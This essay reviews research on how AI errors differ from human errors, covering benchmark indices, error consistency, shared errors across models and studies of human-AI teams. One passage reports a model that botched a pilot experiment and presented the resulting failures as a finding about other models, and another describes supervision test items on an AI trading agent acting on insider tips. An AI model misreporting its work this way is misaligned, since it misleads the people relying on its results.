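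In translation, MQM's weights can reverse a ranking based on the number of errors. But in the 2024 ratings, repeating the evaluation with the same weights also changed first place.

The ranking of medical models depends heavily on whether omissions count. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most restrained of the 31 models but also the least complete, recommending every important action in only 28% of cases. It would drop from first to last if a hospital penalized only missing care instead of only unnecessary care. The average model was about as restrained as the physicians and more complete, so changing the weight of omissions would not put the physicians ahead on these measures, though correcting how the grader counts omissions might.

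## What equal accuracy says about competence and reliability

Changing the severity weights can change which of two systems looks better. Changing the mix of items can do the same, even if every error counts equally, because accuracy is an average over one particular mix. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 items on a test are easy for people and 200 are hard:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy items | 99% | 93% |
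| Accuracy on hard items | 60% | 84% |
| Errors on the 800 easy items | 8 | 56 |
| Errors on the 200 hard items | 80 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 91.2% | 91.2% |

Both make 88 errors, but on easy items the model errs seven times as often as the person. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard items, the model would lead by 88.5% to 79.5%. If e is the share of easy items, the person's lead in percentage points is

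6e − 24(1 − e) = 30e − 24,

which is zero only when e is 0.8. If 95% of the items are easy, as they might be in routine office work, the person leads by 4.5 points. Anyone who knows both accuracies and the mix of their own work can redo this calculation, but a single overall score doesn't give them enough information.

### Close scores on an index

The same thing happens when people compare models with each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An index with more software engineering benchmarks could therefore have put Fable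 first.

Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements on average, but their failures could be quite different. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. When Fable was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it put too much information into it.

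A month later, Epoch gave its work tasks to six models, including the successors of both, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These two had the highest scores on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest why benchmarks can be a poor guide to how well models do at work. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Models also did better on Epoch's clearly defined tasks than on ones that required judgment. This may explain why even the models at the top of the index fell short. But the tasks come from one organization, and the same models could do better or worse elsewhere.

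Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is usable. The average depends on which tasks Epoch includes. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and dropping a task that a model does well lowers the model's average.

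### Judging a system from a few answers

Most users don't know a model's accuracy on each kind of item. They try a few questions and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this way of guessing the *human generalization function* and shows how it can make a better model perform worse in practice.

A hypothetical model can answer only arithmetic questions. A second model can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but it fails on single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who correctly limits the first model to arithmetic gets only right answers. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

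To see how people make such guesses, the team asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether the model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, the new estimate could be less accurate. For example, people who saw Llama 2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model got the arithmetic wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, but failed to judge whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong.

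Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and Alpaca the best, at 0.392. The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

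The evidence for that reversal is weak. With a weight of 99, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people were about 62% confident on those questions, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. These confidence figures are estimates, because the team trained BERT to predict people's responses and used its predictions on 500 pairs of questions. GPT-4's lower error rate also has almost no effect on its score, because two models get nearly the same score if people are equally confident about their errors, even if one errs five times as often.

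A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to the difference between people and models. It used questions on school chemistry and logical deduction that both language models and 15 people had answered. Participants saw one answer and predicted whether whoever gave it would get another question right, without knowing whether it was a person or a model. Their predictions were more accurate for people. People succeeded more often than models when participants expected success, and failed more often than models when participants expected failure. A difference in overall accuracy can't explain both results, because a more accurate group would succeed more often in both cases.

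Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) that this is because language models don't show the patterns of expertise that people do. He adds that users may get better at predicting models with experience. That seems likely, but what they learn can soon be out of date. Epoch, for example, tested Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and its successor in November. The appendix experiment covered only two kinds of question and models from 2024 or earlier, so the difference may be smaller or larger today.

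### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Two equally accurate models can differ in whether they repeat their errors when a user asks the same questions again. Suppose two models are both right 90% of the time on 100 questions. The first fails the same ten questions on every run. The second gets each question right in nine runs out of ten, so its errors fall on different questions each time. If a user asks every question three times and takes the majority answer, the first model still makes ten errors. The second makes about three, even if it gives the same wrong answer every time it misses a question.

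Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the share of runs in which the model answers a question correctly. The average squared distance from a perfect score is then 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared *bias*, the error that remains in the model's average answer. The second is the *variance*, the error that comes from answers changing between runs. Dividing the total variance over all questions by the total of both parts gives the share of error due to variance, which is 0 for the first model above and 0.9 for the second. A model that fails every question on every run also has a share of 0, so a low share doesn't mean a model is good. The team used this calculation for programming tasks, where a model's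 code passes or fails a series of tests. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar calculation based on probabilities.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short runs on the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same. Bigger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the bigger models' errors were no more consistent, and perhaps less so.

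Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, which would annoy a person, and combining the answers. This should help with long reasoning problems, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time.

Many errors in reading images do recur when a model tries again. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested recent models on tasks such as counting objects and clicking on a named item in a screenshot. GPT-6.1 missed 82 of 600 click targets when it looked at the whole screen and then at an enlarged part of it. Voting among three such attempts reduced the misses only to 76.

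Disagreement between two answers can also be a sign that one of them is wrong. A second call to GPT-6.1 disagreed with the first on 17% of its misses, while a cheaper model from another family disagreed on 61%. Part of that advantage came from the cheaper model disagreeing more often overall. Shi and colleagues found that repeated calls helped mainly with objects that a model had listed but that weren't in the picture, because these often didn't recur. The calls also differed in other useful ways, since someone who knew the right answers could have removed 45% of the error in the lists by picking the best of three.

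The two studies are compatible. Locating an item on a screen takes little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues found the most consistent errors where models reasoned least. But the studies used different models and different measures, so the length of reasoning may not explain why their results differ.

Neither study shows whether people's errors recur more than models' errors do. Hägele and colleagues' closest evidence is a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by how incoherently they behave. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem more incoherent to the second. These rankings are evidence only of people's impressions. A direct comparison would have to ask people the same questions several times without letting them remember their answers.

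### One model in many places

Recurring errors matter more when many people rely on the same model. Suppose patients come with 50 equally common kinds of complaint. A model always misdiagnoses one kind and gets the rest right. Each of 50 doctors also always misdiagnoses just one kind, but no two doctors misdiagnose the same one. The model and every doctor are 98% accurate, so over a million cases the model would make about 20,000 errors, and so would the doctors as a group.

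The doctors' errors are spread over all 50 complaints, and a patient misdiagnosed by one doctor can get the right diagnosis from any of the other 49. The model's 20,000 errors all fall on patients with the same complaint, who will get the same wrong diagnosis at every clinic that uses the model. Real doctors' mistakes overlap more than this because they share textbooks and training. A model's errors may vary between runs, which makes its copies behave more like different doctors. A developer can sometimes correct a recurring error everywhere at once, as Waymo tried to do with its cars.

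Using several models instead of one helps less than expected, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues counted these shared errors on multiple-choice tests and simulated how they could affect job applicants. In the simulation, up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter.

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
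|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | about 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The first figure is 0.75 to the 20th power. The last follows from the setup because firms with identical rankings all interview the same quarter.

Not all of those rejections are mistakes. An applicant without the necessary skills should fail everywhere, and human recruiters would also agree about many of these applicants, so random rankings are an unrealistic standard. The team also compared the models' ratings with a person's. When one model rated an applicant higher or lower than the person did, other models tended to do the same, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This correlation probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common, because an oddly low rating from the person would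 make every model appear to have rated that applicant too high.

Some models that look unrelated may be nearly the same. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company that bought both to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing.

Newer models also show signs of shared errors. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* describes a test of AI agents on tasks involving company policies. When two models from different developers failed the same task, they had at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. This measure is generous, because one match among several errors is enough. Toloka, which ran the test, also sells data for AI development.

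People share errors too, and few studies directly compare how often people and models do so. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This suggests that a group of different models offers less variety than a group of different people, though the study looked at creative responses rather than errors.

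### Are AI errors random?

AI errors are more patterned than Schneier and Sanders suggested when they wrote that the errors come at seemingly random times and spread evenly over what a model knows. When GPT-6.1 missed a question, a second call gave a different answer only 17% of the time. If its misses were random, that figure would have been about 86%, because its miss rate is about 14% and the second call would usually have been right. Models from different companies also choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, and Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy falls as questions get harder for people.

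So AI errors have patterns, but they don't have to match the topics people use to organize knowledge. For example, a model might fail on crowded screenshots regardless of which program they show. None of this evidence includes error counts by topic, so it doesn't settle whether errors cluster by topic.

The essay is more convincing about how the errors look to a user. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people made poor predictions about models by using a rule that works fairly well for predicting other people. An error can follow a regular pattern and still surprise users who haven't seen it before. A supervisor who relies on intuition about what is difficult will therefore often check answers that don't need it. Keeping a record of a model's past failures can help the supervisor find the regular errors.

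Schneier and Sanders also say that models are as confident when wrong as when right. If a model's answers vary across repeated runs, the variation is a warning, even if each answer sounds certain. But there is no such warning when the same wrong answer comes back each time, and the repetition may make a user more confident in it.

Their essay dates from January 2025, and some of its examples are out of date. The business professor Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he wrote that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. This is one user's impression, but if he is right, errors such as claiming that cabbages eat goats are now much less likely. Mollick also finds the remaining gaps harder to describe, which would make them harder for users to anticipate.

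### Unlike errors and lesser competence

Schneier and Sanders point out that a person's incomprehensible mistakes often indicate a more serious problem, and that we tend to keep people who make them out of decision-making positions. This is sensible because human skills usually build on each other. Someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus, so a strange failure at addition casts doubt on the skills that depend on it. The economist Alex Imas, whom MIT quotes, similarly sees performance on related problems as a test of whether a model understands the ones it solves.

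Applying this to models takes the human order of difficulty for granted. In the example at the start of this section, the model does worse than the person on easy items and better on hard ones. Someone who ranked the items by how often the model fails them might conclude that the person has strange gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, solved most of the Dutch word puzzles that all three human participants failed to solve, but nobody would conclude that those people don't understand Dutch.

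A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the ability being tested. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 a picture of 173 shapes and asked it to list each shape with its position and state how many there were of each type. The list was perfect, but the totals in the same response added up to 188. The model produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 such pictures, and its stated totals were wrong in 19 of those 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed every shape correctly in 39 pictures and got the totals wrong in all 39. When the researchers used a simple program to count the entries in the lists, the two models' counting errors fell by 71% to 84%. A test that scored only the stated totals would greatly underestimate how well both models see shapes.

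A right answer can also overstate what a system can do. The network that judged almost perfectly whether an outline was closed did little better than chance when Funke and colleagues changed the color or thickness of the lines. Testing it only on the original pictures could not have revealed this. To find out what a person or a model can do, researchers have to change details that shouldn't matter and ask for the same information in more than one form.

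Models don't need to make the same kinds of errors as people. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe, and trained researchers misread p-values just above 0.05. A model without these habits would be more useful, though its errors would be less like a person's. Human-like errors are valuable for some purposes, such as simulating students or studying human vision. For most other work, a system should be judged by how many errors it makes, how much harm they do and whether anyone can catch them.

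Unfamiliar errors are a real disadvantage when someone has to catch them. If a supervisor checks only the 200 hard items in the first example and corrects every error there, 8 of the person's 88 errors remain, compared with 56 of the model's 88. Checking only the 800 easy items would leave 80 of the person's errors and 32 of the model's, but would take four times as much checking.

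## Combining human and model judgments when their errors differ

A supervisor can correct a model's error only if their own judgment of that item is right, so the more errors they share with the model, the fewer they can correct.

### How much a second judgment can add

In the earlier example, a person and a model are each 90% accurate. If both have the same accuracy p, the share of items that both get wrong is (1 − p)² + kappa × p(1 − p).

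| Errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0% | 100% |
| Unrelated (kappa 0) | 1% | 99% |
| Partly shared (kappa 0.44) | 5% | 95% |
| Identical (kappa 1) | 10% | 90% |

The last column shows the highest accuracy possible for any method that chooses between the person's answer and the model's. To reach it, the method must choose correctly every time they disagree. At a kappa of 0.44, they disagree on 10 items in 100, and each is right on five of those. Tossing a coin would settle about five of the disagreements correctly and leave accuracy at 90%, so a method must settle more than half of them correctly to be worth using.

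When a person and a model differ in accuracy, someone choosing between their answers has to be right more often to improve on the more accurate one. Suppose the person is 80% accurate, the model is 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26 items in 100, and the model is right on 18 of those. Always choosing the model's answer is therefore correct in 69% of disagreements, and someone choosing between the answers has to be right more often than that to improve on the model. If the model is 99% accurate, they have to be right in more than 96% of disagreements.

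### Weighting answers by confidence

One way to settle a disagreement is to favor the more confident judgment. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,200 ImageNet photographs at four levels of noise. The 145 participants sorted the pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks gave a probability for each category. The participants never saw the networks' answers, and a statistical model combined the judgments afterwards.

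The statistical model assumes that every judge, human or machine, has a hidden score for each category. Let d be how far the right category's average score lies above the others, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' scores. The best combination of two judges then has

d of the pair = √[(d1² + d2² − 2ρ × d1 × d2) / (1 − ρ²)].

For two equally able judges, this simplifies to d × √[2 / (1 + ρ)], so a pair gains more when its scores are less correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. At equal ability, pairing a person with a network therefore raises d by about 20%, compared with about 8% for two people.

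Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as a gain only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, their formula implies that the weaker judge's d must be at least about 79% of the stronger one's. AlexNet sometimes fell below this threshold, and a second person was then more useful. A network above the threshold could still help a person more than a second person would, even if the network was less accurate than the person it helped.

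Confidence helped most on the noisiest pictures. The mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only the chosen categories, and 68.6% when it also used people's confidence. Accuracy reached 74.8% when the statistical model also used the networks' probabilities and corrected for each judge's typical mistakes.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler method on the same pictures and found that taking confidence into account did not help, because the networks were nearly always very confident. It did help when neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models had to tell real research abstracts from copies with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings,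 adding an expert no longer reliably helped. The researchers deliberately avoided models that were far better than the experts, so the result may not extend to today's strongest models.

### People who see the model's answer

In practice, a person usually sees the model's answer and then makes the final decision. Over 95% of the human-AI systems in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, worked this way. The paper measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

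The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study in the review found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

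Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. These people also have to settle more of their disagreements with the AI correctly to gain from the combination. If errors were unrelated and people kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, they had to settle more than 69% of the disagreements about reviews correctly to beat the AI, and they got about 60% right. For birds, they needed only 61% to beat their own accuracy and got about 86% right.

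Generative AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for the second comparison, because few studies also test the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

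Doctors can also leave much of a model's ability unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Yet *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that, on over 2,000 cases, mixed groups of physicians and models beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians in the trial may have had useful knowledge that the model lacked, but may not have known when to prefer the model's answer.

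### Doctors who answer first

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study combined decisions that keep every answer on which a person and an AI agree. They prove that such decisions can outperform both the person and the AI only if two conditions hold when the two disagree. The person must be right in more than half of the cases where the decision follows the person, and the AI must be right in more than half of the cases where it follows the AI.

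In seven clinical studies, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often doctors kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Kept right answer | Switched to right answer |
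|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

The combination beat both the doctors and the AI only in the last three studies, where the doctors were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the doctors seem to have trusted the AI too little. They kept about 85% or more of the right answers that the AI contradicted, but accepted at most 41% of the AI's corrections. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute these four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Five of the seven studies used a simulated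 AI, and doctors may treat a real one differently.

The X-ray study also shows that discussing a case, or taking a second look, can correct errors that can't be fixed by choosing between the doctor's and the AI's first answers. In 10 of the 14 cases where both were wrong at first, the doctor's final decision was right.

### Fewer corrections with an AI assistant

People who see an AI's suggestions before answering can have the opposite problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 online workers to answer 3,957 questions, many of which resemble the work of supervising AI, such as judging whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Sampura Research led the study, working with researchers from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations.

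Three people answered each question without help, and the team used their most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions. People were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Always choosing correctly between the two answers would give 78.0% accuracy. Kappa is about 0.39, so people and Sonnet shared many errors but far from all of them. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more. On the questions held back for testing, the best possible accuracy was 74.9% for the two models together and at least 78.1% for either model paired with people. The possible improvement may be smaller in ordinary work, because the team deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes.

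The team then tested two kinds of assistance, again with three people per question. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's divided questions.

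These averages don't show that suggestions made people much less accurate on the questions the models got wrong. On questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help but only 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Assistance roughly made up for this loss by raising accuracy on the questions the models got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. But because people corrected fewer of the models' mistakes, there was less to gain from combining their answers with the models'. With Sonnet's suggestions, the best possible accuracy of people and Sonnet together fell from 78.0% to about 72%.

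In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report. The official answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three people without help agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers, and its reason for calling the report deceptive was that the agent had tried to hide the true basis for the trade. All three people who saw the suggestions called the report deceptive, and they were less confident on average than those without help.

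Offering several answers did little to prevent such errors. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Gemini's method often left people little to do, filling in 96% of the parts on questions about different cultures.

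The study can't establish that assistance caused the drop in corrections, because the team ran each condition separately and has no record of random assignment. Some of the drop may also come from weaker assistants, since on two sets of questions the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people. On one of those sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Still, the result fits earlier evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on questions where the AI's confidence was low, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than because they caught wrong ones.

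### Choosing automatically between the answers

Shi and colleagues also tested rules that use confidence to choose automatically between the human's answer and the model's, across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

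Confidence was too weak a guide to which of Sonnet's answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repeated errors were a particular problem. On 39 questions about unsafe instructions for household robots, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule that measured confidence by agreement between attempts kept Sonnet's answer each time.

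Knowing how a model tends to fail can help people decide when to replace its answers with their own. The cultural questions asked whether each of several statements was true. Among the questions that only people or only Sonnet got entirely right, people were right on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, it was right on 133 and people on 20. Using people's answers only when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have added a net 73 correct answers across the 1,227 questions, about six percentage points more than Sonnet alone. This rule was found in hindsight and depends on the test, since 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement. A real workplace would need to find such patterns in past errors and check that they continue.

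### Should a model make the same errors as its checker?

Steyvers and colleagues recommend AI advice that is as independent as possible from human judgment, and note that this conflicts with the goal of building models that process images as people do. People can more easily foresee a model's errors when they are human-like, but are also more likely to make the same errors themselves.

Which kind of error is better depends partly on how much time there is to check. Suppose a model makes 10 errors on 100 items and the person checking it is 90% accurate. The table shows how many of the model's errors the checker would catch on average, if they judged each item independently and always acted on their own judgment.

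| The model's errors | Caught by checking 20 items | Caught by checking all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| On 20 items that people find hard, five errors shared | 5 | 5 |
| Scattered at random, one error shared | 1.8 | 9 |
| On 20 other items known in advance, one error shared | 9 | 9 |

When time is short, the checker catches more of the human-like errors than of the scattered ones, and would have to examine about 56 items to catch five scattered errors. The best case is a model whose errors are regular but unlike the checker's, such as Sonnet, which marks too many statements as true.

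Checkers miss more errors in practice than the table assumes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent. They were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that caused no visible failure. Sometimes they missed these defects because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. Large errors are easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

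People can also lose trust in a model when its errors differ from their own. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model a person who ignores the AI when confident and otherwise follows it with probability r, the rate at which the AI agrees with them on items they are confident about. Suppose that on the other items, the person alone would be right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. The person's accuracy on those items is then 79% if r is 0.95, but 74% if r is 0.70.

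One proposed solution is to train two models, one to agree with the person where the person is confident and another to be accurate where the person is unsure. In a simulation based on real data about people's accuracy and confidence, this raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard model. But the first model would repeat the person's confident mistakes. This doesn't lower accuracy in the simulation, because confident people in it never take advice. Real people sometimes do, and they are unlikely to look for a mistake when they feel sure and the AI agrees with them.
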